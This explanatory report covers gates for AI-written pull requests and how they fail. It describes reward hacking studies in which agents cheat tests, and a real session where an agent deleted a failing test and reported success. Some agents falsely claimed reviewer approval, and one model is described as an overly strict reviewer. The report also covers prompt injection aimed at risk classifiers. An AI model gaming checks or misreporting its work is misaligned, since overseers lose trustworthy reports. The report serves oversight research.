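Using a classifier lets persuasive text influence the decision again. Anthropic warns that what an author writes in a pull request "can steer a classifier's answer" and so reduce the number of reviewers the pull request needs. It advises teams to protect important paths with a rule that doesn't use a classifier.

The engineer Daine Mawer, in *Claude Approvals: Should AI Approve Your Pull Requests?* (2026), proposes a stricter principle, that classifiers may add reviewers but never remove them. In symbols:

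required people = max(people required by facts, people required by the classifier)

If the coded facts require one human reviewer for patch A, the gate requires at least one, even if the patch's author fully controls the classifier. A mistaken classifier can therefore only cause extra review. The drawback is that the classifier never saves reviewers time, because a change can skip human review only if the coded facts already allow it.

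*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers use a classifier to decide whether a change needs review by zero, one or two people, although some paths always need a person. A failed test blocks the merge, and so does an open finding from either of two model reviews, one of which covers security. A merge queue then repeats the tests on the latest code. Blocking on findings is the team's own rule, since the product's findings neither approve nor block a pull request by themselves, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*.

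From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests this team merged more than doubled, and the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, but they are the vendor's own and cover the whole process, so we can't tell how much the classifier contributed. The revert rate also excludes problems that nobody noticed.

The accuracy of a classifier's risk rating matters for both approaches, but much more when a low rating can remove a reviewer.

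### Trying a policy in observe mode

A team can run a new policy in observe mode, where the check reports what the policy would have decided but Claude approves nothing. According to *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic recommends that most customers do this before making the check binding.

The trial needs to be fairly long. Suppose the policy would have passed n changes without human review, and reviewers who checked them anyway found nothing wrong. If the policy passes bad changes at a true rate of r, the chance of seeing none in n is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A hundred clean changes are still compatible with a rate of 3%, and it takes a thousand to lower that upper limit to 0.3%. This assumes reviewers catch every bad change, so the real rate could be higher.

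Observe mode can also affect pull requests. ryanvale (2026) points out in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* that automatic Code Reviews generally stop for a pull request once the policy covers every file in it, unless a matching rule mentions Code Review. A team that adds a policy file as a supposedly harmless trial might therefore get fewer reviews. The check usually ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as passing, so a green result doesn't mean anyone reviewed the code.

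If the policy on the default branch is unusable, the Approvals check fails until someone repairs it, even in observe mode. But if someone writing a policy forgets the line that sets the mode, Approvals enforces the policy immediately, which is the riskier default for a policy that lets Claude approve changes.

### How a change can merge unseen

Anthropic lists several ways in which a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

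- The team hasn't made the check required in GitHub, so a pull request can merge whatever the check reports.
- The policy sets one seat, and the author fills it. With zero seats, a pull request written by a bot can merge when no person has looked at it at all.
- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude's approval counts as that one.
- A rule lets Claude approve but doesn't make approval depend on a review. Such a rule doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude can approve code that nothing has examined.

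Cornelißen notes that the last case is worse when GitHub merges approved changes automatically, because no later step then prompts anyone to look at them.

In each of these cases, every component applies its rule correctly, but a gap arises because a word like "approval" means different things in different places. The shop's engineers may have set "one approval required" in GitHub when only people could approve. If so, the setting stopped requiring a person's approval when they turned on Claude Approvals.

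An author with write access fills a seat without approving anything, which is the easiest case to overlook. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix the double charge, then opens the pull request under their own name without reading patch A. If the policy sets one seat, the engineer has met its requirement for human approval. By contrast, GitHub's rule for Copilot doesn't count the requester's approval.

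Anthropic seems to have chosen this default on purpose. Osmani, Lunt and Wang say their team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. That may suit a team with several model reviews, gradual releases and quick ways to undo a change. Mawer objects to offering the same arrangement in a starter policy, which requires no one but the author once Code Review passes. A team that copies it may have none of the other safeguards.

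Mawer also found a gap in the list of protected files. Approvals always requires a person for changes to its own policy and classifier files and to a few others, including the file that assigns code owners. The list leaves out `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which contain standing instructions for coding agents, and the `.github` folder, which usually holds the test configuration. An agent could therefore weaken the instructions that later agents follow, and the starter policy would require only the author's involvement. By contrast, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that the same product's command for opening a pull request will not commit pending changes to `CLAUDE.md` or to anything in `.github`, so a developer has to commit them by hand.

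Teams can close most of these gaps with coded rules. A policy can exclude authors from its seats, so that one seat requires one person other than the author. *AI in the PR review loop*, part of an Anthropic course, recommends requiring review from code owners in GitHub, because a plain count of approvals may include a bot's. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) announced that GitHub can also require a set number of reviews from a named team for chosen files. The shop could use this to require one review from its payments team on every change to the payments folder, whatever Claude decides.

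### Mergedog: approval first, agent second

In the gates described so far, the agent does its work and then something decides whether to accept it. *mergedog*, by ezyang, describes a tool that puts a person's approval first. The tool is for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library that receives many changes from outside contributors. Even a good change may need days of small repairs before its tests pass, so once a maintainer has approved a pull request, the tool has an agent make those repairs.

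In Mergedog, the approval covers the exact state of the code at that moment and the visible text on the pull request page. The program halts if anything new arrives from an untrusted source, so a contributor can't get approval for harmless code and then add something else. To protect the agent, Mergedog also shows it only text that a person could have read. It removes the earlier history of the change and any parts of the page that a reviewer could easily miss, such as collapsed sections, because either could contain a prompt injection.

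An ordinary program runs the main loop. It checks that the latest commit is trusted, starts the tests and waits for the results. If they fail, it calls Claude, which either makes one commit to fix the problem or, if the failure looks unrelated to the change, makes none. When the tests pass, the program brings in recent changes from the main branch if the code is more than a week out of date, then runs another set of tests. When those pass, it posts a summary of every Claude session and waits for a person to comment "@pytorchbot merge".

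Ezyang describes two pull requests. The first had seven failures. Claude attributed three to a network time-out, one to a test that ran for over 30 minutes and three to a test already known to be unreliable, so it made no changes. Ezyang agreed and merged the pull request. The second failed on a new version of Python and on a formatting rule. Claude fixed this in about four minutes by editing two files, which avoided another exchange with the contributor that would have taken days.

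The tool's developer picked these two cases, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude is right. The first does show a limit of coded gates. A rule that returns every patch with a failed test would have returned this one for any of its seven failures, although its code was apparently fine. Someone had to judge which failures mattered, and in mergedog a person decides, with advice from the model.

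Mergedog also treats its own commits as trusted, so the merged version may include code that Claude wrote after the maintainer approved the contributor's version. A person can inspect that code before giving the merge command, but they may read only the summary the tool provides. Copilot's approval, by contrast, lapses when the code changes. That is safer, but applying the same rule to people's approvals would bring back the repeated reviews that mergedog is meant to avoid. A middle course would keep an approval valid after small repairs, such as formatting fixes, and require a new one for anything larger.

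### Which questions suit code

A coded policy consists of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about a proposal. A predicate suits code when the answer is a fact that exists outside the model's own text and any correct program would get the same answer from it. Paths, sizes, counts, test outcomes and spending limits usually qualify. Whether a design is sound or a summary is fair does not, though code can often check part of such a question:

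| Question | What code can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch affect payments? | Whether it changes files in the payments folder | Whether a change elsewhere alters how payments behave |
| Does the shop charge once per order? | Whether a test counts one charge at a simulated bank | Whether the test covers the situations that matter |
| Have enough people agreed? | How many people other than the author approved this version | Whether they read it |
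| Is the design sound? | Whether the code follows stated rules about which parts may use which | Whether the next programmer can safely build on it |
| Is the summary fair? | Whether it mentions every report and copies the figures correctly | Whether it gives each finding its proper weight |

Even simple predicates need careful definitions. Suppose the shop lets its agents spend $100 a day on cloud services, and they have spent $60 when two agents each request $30 at the same moment. The gate checks each request against the $60, finds a total of $90, and allows both, which brings spending to $120. To enforce the limit, the gate has to reserve the first $30 before it considers the second request. It also has to take the price from the supplier's records, not from the agent.

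The summary is harder to check with code. Suppose three agents review patch B. Two find only formatting problems, and the third warns that customers might still pay twice if the connection drops during a retry. The orchestrator's summary reads, "Three reviews found minor issues, including one about retries." It mentions every review and contains no false number, so it would pass any coded check like those in the table, but it would mislead the person who has to approve the patch. A rule could require the summary to quote each reviewer's most serious finding in full. Code can check the quotation, but a person or a model would still have to decide which finding is the most serious.

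## What happens when code decides on the strength of a model's risk rating?

A coded gate works well on facts, but no stored field records how likely a patch is to break the checkout. Several companies now have a model rate this risk and let a program compare the rating with a threshold, with a few hard rules that take priority. In the online shop, the rule might be:

```
if tests failed:                     return
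else if a protected file changed:    escalate
else if risk_rating < 20:            pass
else:                                escalate
```

The hard rules limit the harm a bad rating can do. The code rejects a patch that fails its tests, even if the model rates its risk at zero. But when no hard rule applies, the rating determines the decision.

Suppose the model rates patch A at 12, patch B at 35 and patch C at 4. Patch C would pass. Its low rating is reasonable, because changing three lines on a receipt is unlikely to break anything, but the patch won't stop the second charge. A risk rating estimates the chance that a change does harm, so the shop still needs a separate check that the change does what it is meant to do.

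Mawer would let classifiers only add reviewers. At Meta and the web hosting company Vercel, a low risk rating can remove the need for a reviewer.

### How a hidden preference passes through a threshold

Code that applies a fixed threshold can treat equally risky patches differently, because the model may rate them differently. Suppose it rates harmless patches with long explanations at 18 on average, and harmless patches with short ones at 23. In both groups the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. If patches rated below 20 pass without review, about 60% of those with long explanations pass, but only about 35% of the others do. Reading the rule wouldn't reveal this difference, because the rule contains only the threshold.

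Such a tilt is easier to measure in ratings than in choices. The shop can have the model rate the same patch twice, once with each explanation, and average the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 20 patches are enough to detect a 5-point shift with the usual 80% power. Detecting a 60:40 split in a model's choices takes about 190 comparisons.

If a model can return only "low" or "high" and the program approves every "low", the model is making the decision, as with the yes-or-no field in Microsoft's Conductor example. Even with a rating from 0 to 100, the model may decide first and then pick a number to match if the prompt tells it which ratings lead to approval.

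Edward Yang, the PyTorch developer who described mergedog under the username ezyang, ran into an unstated preference of this kind. Yang (2026), in *AI Agents*, found Claude "overly aggressive as a code reviewer" and wrote down when a problem should block a change. The guidance covers problems that existed before the change, suspected problems that a reviewer can't confirm from the code at hand, and low-stakes problems. Excessive strictness is fairly easy to notice because it annoys the people who write the code, but nobody complains when a reviewer is too lenient towards their patches.

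A rating can also drift while the threshold stays the same. At the customer service software company Intercom, engineers mark an approving agent's comments as helpful or unhelpful, and Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* explains that this feedback continually reshapes the agent's guidance. The feedback probably makes the reviews more useful. But engineers have some reason to mark unwelcome criticism of their code as unhelpful, so it could also make the agent more lenient over time, though this is a guess based on incentives rather than a measured effect.

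### How Meta's RADAR decides

The largest published example of the mixed design is RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Meta built it because human reviewers could no longer keep up with the code. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and Meta attributes over 80% of that growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

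RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the change. Some changes come from codemods, programs that edit code in bulk, for example to rename a function everywhere. People approve a deterministic codemod once, and its changes then skip individual review. RADAR checks each change from a codemod that uses a language model.

Other changes come from runbooks, which are stored prompts that have an AI agent do a recurring job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if, over the past 60 days, it caused no production incidents, few of its changes were reverted or rejected, and enough were merged to judge it by. Each runbook also has a daily limit, and Meta permanently bars some that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

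Human authors need a suitable role or a recent history of contributions, and must be in their team's rotation for responding to failures. RADAR also excludes open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, unfinished or previously rejected changes, and changes that contain listed phrases or touch listed files.

Next comes the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. RADAR converts the score to a percentile and applies a different default cut-off to each kind of author:

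| Source of the change | Changes that can continue |
|---|---|
| A person | The safest 5% |
| A bot or runbook not on the approved list | The safest 20% |
| An approved runbook with a strong safety record | The safest 50% |

A language model then reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as formatting or added tests, or risky ones, such as likely bugs or security holes. The change passes only if every part is in a safe category and the model reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If there is any risk signal, the change goes to a person.

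RADAR also runs deterministic checks, including one that confirms the automated tests are in an allowed state. An approved bot change then waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it. Changes by human authors have two levels of approval. A change that passes the checks above can land immediately and get its human review afterwards, while one that meets stricter criteria needs no human review.

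Organisations within Meta can adjust these settings. One has relaxed the risk-score cut-off for bot changes so much that it has almost no effect, and relies on the language model instead. If Meta recalculates its percentile cut-offs on current changes, the safest 50% still qualify even in a month when every change is riskier than usual. A cut-off at a fixed probability of harm would let fewer changes through in such a month, as long as the score stayed accurate.

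### What RADAR's results can show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These ratios would look good even if RADAR's review caught nothing, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause harm. The paper illustrates the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes will cause an incident. The 100 flagged changes would include six of these, and the other 900 would include four. The incident rate would be 6% among the flagged changes and 0.44% among the rest, a 13.5-fold difference due to sorting alone. Meta's ratios compare different groups from these, but its cut-offs are stricter than this one, and its eligibility rules also favour safer changes.

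The paper's results also include deterministic codemods, which are likely to be very safe for reasons unrelated to a model's rating, and it does not report them separately. It also calculates revert and incident rates over all reviewed changes, including the 38% that RADAR did not land itself. If none of that 38% ever landed, the revert and incident rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high, or roughly one half and one thirty-first of the respective rates for other changes.

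A company would want to know whether the same low-risk changes would have done better with a human reviewer. A footnote seems to mean that experts examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, this is more direct evidence than the ratios, but it rests on opinions formed after the incidents.

Meta could answer this properly with a randomised trial that sends a random half of the changes RADAR is ready to approve to human reviewers. Detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, for example, would take about 23,500 changes in each group, and RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 in one day. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) have already used randomised safety trials at Meta for an earlier AI code review tool. According to the RADAR paper, its own results don't come from random assignment and may reflect other differences between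 the groups.

Meta also relaxed a cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and concluded that this raised the number of approvals without harming safety. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The paper doesn't give the earlier rate, so readers can't tell how much it rose. The revert and incident figures cover all 535,290 reviewed changes, not just those reviewed after the cut-off moved, so they might not show a rise in harm among the newly eligible changes.

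The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, a reduction of about 70%, or that they took 330% longer, a reduction of about 77%. The paper also reports a 35% reduction in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review. This figure is possible, but it has the same selection problem, since easy changes tend to close quickly with any reviewer.

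### PyTorch's GreenLight

Meta's design has spread to PyTorch, the open-source library that mergedog serves. In May, PyTorch (2026) announced that it would build an open-source version of RADAR, which would approve changes only from maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. PyTorch aimed to remove delay for changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that a system named GreenLight was approving maintainers' pull requests by November.

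Restricting approval to maintainers' changes is a hard rule about trust, and it provides much of the protection. A stranger gains nothing by writing a persuasive comment to lower the rating, because the system doesn't approve strangers' changes. The rule doesn't protect against a maintainer's own coding agent, which may have read that comment elsewhere. PyTorch's guide covers this case with a norm rather than a program. Authors who use AI as a substitute for writing code by hand should read every line, and they remain responsible for it.

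RADAR excludes open-source code, so GreenLight applies the method to a kind of code that Meta's internal system leaves to people. RADAR's safety record and cut-offs may not carry over to PyTorch, which would have to measure its own results.

### Vercel's trial

Vercel tested a simpler system on its largest repository, which receives over 400 pull requests a week. It published its own account of the test, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, in April 2026. Vercel sells the kind of tools it describes, but the account gives enough detail to examine the result.

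Before the trial, pull requests waited 29 hours on average to merge, and reviewers approved more than half of them without a comment. Vercel concluded that those reviews were achieving little. That doesn't quite follow, because developers may take more care when they know that someone will review their code.

A Gemini model reads each pull request's code changes, title and description, and labels it "high" or "low" risk. Under its instructions, changes to payments, authentication, security, infrastructure and data integrity are high risk, and changes to areas such as styling, tests and documentation are low risk. Two hard rules override the label. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to files with designated owners always need a person. Because there are only two labels, the model in effect decides every case these rules don't cover.

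Vercel introduced the system in three steps. The model first labelled pull requests without affecting them, while the team spent about three weeks improving the prompt. Engineers could then see the labels and mark them as wrong. Finally, low-risk pull requests could merge without a reviewer. The company had decided in advance to stop if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate, or if the engineers turned against the system.

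| | Low-risk, no human review | Low-risk, human review |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 671 | 513 |
| Reverted | 0 | 2 |
| Median time to merge | 0.5 hours | 2.3 hours |

The comparison is better than Meta's because both groups had the same label, but authors chose which group their pull requests were in. Vercel reports that 43% of low-risk pull requests got a voluntary review, which matches 513 out of 1,184, so the reviewed group seems to be changes that someone wanted a second opinion on. These may have been harder, which would make them slower to merge and more likely to fail.

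The revert counts are also too small to show a difference. If review made no difference, both reverts would land in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. Vercel notes that zero reverts in the other group's 671 pull requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. The trial would have needed about 6,000 pull requests in each group to detect a doubling of the reviewed group's 0.39% rate. The result does rule out a disastrous revert rate, which the company most needed to know before continuing.

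The trial may have improved the reviews that people still did. Large, high-risk changes got their first review after 9.0 hours on average instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%. They may have been reading more carefully, or the model's warning may have prompted them to mention security. In the one rollback linked to an incident, the model had labelled the change high risk and a person had approved it anyway.

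### The security changes that Vercel's model labels "low"

Vercel's model labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The remaining 7% and 8% could merge without review unless a hard rule stopped them. If 20 of the 400 weekly pull requests concerned security, one or two a week would be handled wrongly by Vercel's own definition. Some of these may be harmless, such as a corrected comment in a security file. Vercel doesn't explain how it assigned changes to each category.

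The revert rate is weak evidence about this group because a security hole may go unnoticed for months, while a broken page is reverted within hours. Two security changes a week would also barely affect an average over hundreds of styling fixes. Vercel would learn more if people reviewed a sample of the low-risk changes afterwards, with extra attention to those near sensitive code.

Vercel's model must quote lines from the change before it gives a label, and it defaults to "low" if it finds no evidence of risk. This ties the label to the code, but it works badly for risks that aren't visible in the changed lines. If a new administration page lacks a permission check, there may be no suspicious line to quote. The same is true when a harmless-looking edit breaks a program elsewhere that the model never sees. Vercel also tunes the model to prefer unnecessary reviews over missed risks, but this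 helps only when the change shows some sign of danger.

RADAR's language model has the opposite default. It has to place every part of a change in a safe category, and anything that doesn't fit goes to a person. That default suits the shop's checkout better, although it would send more harmless patches to review.

Vercel's gate approves a pull request when the model returns a valid answer that reports no risk, but sends it to a person if the model fails or returns an invalid answer. Vercel calls this fallback "fail-open", but falling back to human review is failing closed.

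Vercel also prepared for authors who try to manipulate the rating. It removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions, tests the model against three kinds of attack before each release, and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. The model has no tools, so an attack can only make it return the wrong label. But an attacker would want a high-risk change labelled "low", so Vercel understates the worst case when it describes it as the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request.

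### Models that can only block

A rating can also be grounds for stopping a change that would otherwise merge. OpenAI trained a dedicated code reviewer that can search a whole repository and run code, and it automatically reviews every pull request inside the company. In September 2026, the news digest Four Signals relayed a report that such a reviewer can now stop engineers' changes (*OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code*).

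A model that can only block changes can't approve anything that the other checks would have stopped. Its hidden preferences lead to false blocks, which engineers notice and dispute, instead of false passes. These blocks can still be unfair. If the model rates an unfamiliar coding style as risky, people who write that way will wait longer. And if engineers start to assume that unblocked code is good, they may review it less carefully.

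The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare gives its reviewing model less discretion. Its engineering standards use the words "should" and "must", and each standard is either approved or enforced. The model looks for violations, and the standard's wording and status determine what happens next. A violation of an approved standard leads only to a recommendation. If a change violates a "must" in an enforced standard, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the change, depending on severity. Of nearly 230,000 violations the model flagged, almost 16,000, or about 7%, caused it to withhold approval.

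The model can still miss a violation or report one that isn't there, and its severity rating still affects the outcome. But people have decided in advance which findings are important enough to stop work. If Yang's reviewer had worked this way, its strictness would have produced many comments but few blocked changes.

### Combining ratings by formula or by impression

When a gate has several ratings, a program can combine them by a formula, or a model can judge them as a whole. Psychologists have studied the same choice with human judges. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and simple statistical rules, and the rules did at least as well in almost all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending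 on the analysis, and clearly worse in 6% to 16%.

In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found a larger gap in hiring. Predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with later performance when a formula combined test scores and other information. The correlation was 0.28 when experts combined the information in their heads, even though they knew the jobs and organisations.

The usual explanation is that a formula always gives the same fact the same weight, while a person gives it more weight on some days than on others. Meehl also described an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. RADAR allows for such cases by letting a single risk signal stop a change, however good the change's other ratings are.

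Part of this evidence applies to models. In the experiments by Ji and colleagues, a program that combined a judge's ranking with the number of agents supporting each answer did better than the judge's first choice, but only by about two percentage points. Consistency may also matter less for models, since Im's judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time.

The tasks also differ. An expert assessing a job applicant can only weigh clues about future performance, but a code reviewer can sometimes see the bug itself. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes an example from Customer.io, a marketing software company. A background job needed only a user's ID and activity, but it sent an outside service an object that also contained names and email addresses. The code was valid and the tests passed. The company's model found the leak by tracing the data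 through the program. A formula that weighed file counts and test results would not have found it.

Customer.io's system therefore uses models to read each change and fixed stages to combine their findings. It first assesses how complex the change is, then raises the level if the change touches a risky area such as permissions, and only then considers tests and other safeguards. Good tests increase the system's confidence but can't make a complex change count as simple. This order prevents one impressive feature from biasing the whole assessment. Bates reports no production incidents after more than 500 approvals, and a median merge time of 33 minutes compared with 3.5 hours before. As at Meta, the approved changes were the easier ones, while the 3.5-hour figure covers all changes.

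RADAR requires a change to pass every check instead of adding the ratings together. This makes false passes rare and false blocks common. For example, if three checks each miss 20% of bad changes and wrongly stop 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of bad changes would get through, but 27.1% of good ones would go to a person. A weighted formula could let strong evidence from one check make up for slight doubt in another, but the team would need records of past changes and their outcomes to set the weights. Without such records, the human studies offer little support for any particular formula.

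### Model outputs as evidence in a Bayesian update

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general way to combine what models report. An orchestrator, the program that coordinates the models, would keep a probability for each possible state of the world, such as "this patch is sound", and treat every model's message as evidence about which state holds. The models wouldn't need to reason this way.

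For a question with two answers, the program updates its odds after each message:

new odds = old odds × (P(message if sound) / P(message if unsound))^α

The two probabilities come from the reviewer's record on earlier patches. The exponent α is a reliability weight, and a value below 1 makes the message count for less.

Suppose 70% of the shop's patches are sound, so the odds that a patch is sound start at 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A reviewing model approves 90% of sound patches and 30% of unsound ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by 3, to 7, which is a probability of 87.5%. If a second, equally good reviewer makes independent errors, its approval raises the odds to 21 and the probability to 95.5%.

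The program can also calculate whether a second review is worthwhile. If the shop merges patches only above 95%, the program would send this one to a person after a single approval. A second reviewer has an 82.5% chance of approving, which would let the patch merge without taking the person's time. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend another call only when its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

The result depends on whether the two reviewers are independent. If the second is a copy of the first and always agrees with it, its approval adds no information, and the true probability that the patch is sound stays at 87.5%. The shop would expect about one unsound patch in 22 but get one in eight. With α = 0.5 for the second reviewer, the probability rises only to 92.4%, and the patch goes to a person. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend such discounts whenever models share prompts, data or architecture.

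They also suggest a way to learn the weights. Each agent receives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the program assigned to the actual outcome based on the agent's message. The penalty is 0.69 if the message implied a 50% chance of that outcome and 4.6 if it implied 1%. Agents with larger total penalties get smaller weights. The program shouldn't use a model's stated confidence directly as a probability, since models often overestimate their chance of success. It would instead treat a confidence of 8 out of 10 as another message and interpret it by how often changes with that rating turned out well.

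This is a proposal, and Papamarkou and colleagues present their examples as starting points, not tested systems. They concede that simple prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks and that little evidence shows such systems fail for lack of explicit probabilities. They expect benefits in longer and more costly work.

Getting the outcome data may be the hardest part. Their coding example predicts whether a patch will pass its tests, but the shop can usually run the tests itself, and patch C would pass them. The shop needs to know whether customers still pay twice, which may take weeks to emerge. It also never learns how rejected patches would have turned out, so its outcome records cover only the patches it merged. It could fill some of the gap by having people examine a random sample of rejected patches.

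Calibration doesn't remove a reviewer's hidden preference either. Suppose the reviewer approves 90% of sound patches regardless of explanation length, but approves 50% of unsound patches with long explanations and 10% of those with short ones. If long and short explanations are equally common, the overall approval rate for unsound patches is 30%, and the program gives every approved patch an 87.5% chance of being sound. The correct figure is 80.8% for patches with long explanations and 95.5% for those with short ones. The shop can fix this by estimating the approval rates separately for long and short explanations, but only after someone suspects that length matters.

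## How do coded gates fail?

A coded gate can fail because it measures a stand-in for the real goal. The online shop wants one charge per order, but its tests check only the receipt, so Patch C passes the gate every time. A gate can also fail because its rules don't cover a case, because it blocks so much good work that people add exceptions, or because a threshold reflects a preference that nobody discussed.

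### Passing the check without doing the task

Patch C could be an honest mistake, but agents sometimes exploit a flaw in a check to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

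The test can distinguish models with very different scores, but not models with similar ones. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios also include cheating unrelated to tests, such as deleting a file that another team still needed. Still, a company that switched its coding agents from one model to another could get many more false passes, even if its gate's code stayed the same.

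How often agents cheat on unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, can depend heavily on the circumstances. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, then told agents to follow the written task, so any pass meant that the agent had cheated. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks in large code bases but 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. When the tests contradicted one another, it passed 54% of the tasks in large code bases.

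More capable models generally cheated more in that study, but in Gray Swan's newer results, some of the strongest current models have the lowest cheating rates.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied teams of agents on programming problems that each had one faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating. Agents running GPT-5.6-Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone and 33% of the time in a team's first round. After a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

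Vaid traced the rise in the first round to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, 4 of 68 did. Publishing a gate's rules can therefore encourage cheating, at least in some models. The results also suggest that one false pass can lead to others. If patch C merges, later agents may find it in the code base and treat it as an example of accepted work.

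These experiments invite cheating, so their rates don't apply to everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A gate that ignores such claims can still fail if the records it reads are wrong. At Bashi AI, for example, a script recorded failed checks as passing.

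### Wrong patches that pass honestly

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, points out that an agent can also pass weak tests without cheating. It counts code that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones as cheating only if the code also shows signs of being written to fit the visible tests.

Much of the evidence on weak tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, with tests taken from the developers' own fixes. Three groups rechecked patches that had passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three tools. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,041 patches from 30 agents. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 296 pull requests written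 by AI.

| Second check | Passing patches that failed it |
|---|---|
| All the tests the project already had | 7.8% |
| Inspection of a sample that behaved differently from the developers' fix | About 11% (estimate for all passing patches) |
| New tests designed to catch plausible but wrong patches | 19.8% |
| Maintainers' decision on whether to merge | About half |

The figures differ partly because they reflect different standards. Maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, and the agents could not respond to their comments. The errors behind the 7.8% figure are the easiest to avoid, because the benchmark ran only the test files that changed with the original fix. Running the whole test suite on every patch would catch them.

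The new tests caught subtler mistakes. One task required a program to convert a database password to text before using it. The original test included only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

A shop's own tests may be better or worse than the benchmark's.

### Cases the rules do not cover

Suppose the shop's policy requires two reviewers for the payments folder and none for small changes elsewhere. An agent changes three lines in a shared price-rounding function that the checkout uses. The gate passes the change because it's small and outside the payments folder. Escalating every change that matches no rule wouldn't catch this one, because it matches the rule for small changes. Asking a model to spot such cases helps only partly, as Vercel's mislabelled security changes show.

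Tests also have gaps, and Yu, Cao and colleagues distinguish code that no test runs from code that tests run without properly checking the result. A program can find the first kind by recording which lines the tests run, and a gate can refuse a patch containing lines that no test runs. That wouldn't stop patch C, because the receipt test runs all three lines the patch changes.

It also wouldn't reveal a case the patch's author forgot. Patch A blocks a second charge with the same order number. If a customer presses the button twice and the shop creates two order numbers, the customer may still pay twice, even though the tests run every line of the patch. Someone has to think of that case or learn about it from a complaint.

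### False blocks and exceptions

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that could make correct solutions fail. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned. OpenAI chose problems that were likely to have faults, but these 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

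The four maintainers found far fewer false blocks. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample is small and came from three projects, so the rate for ordinary tasks is uncertain.

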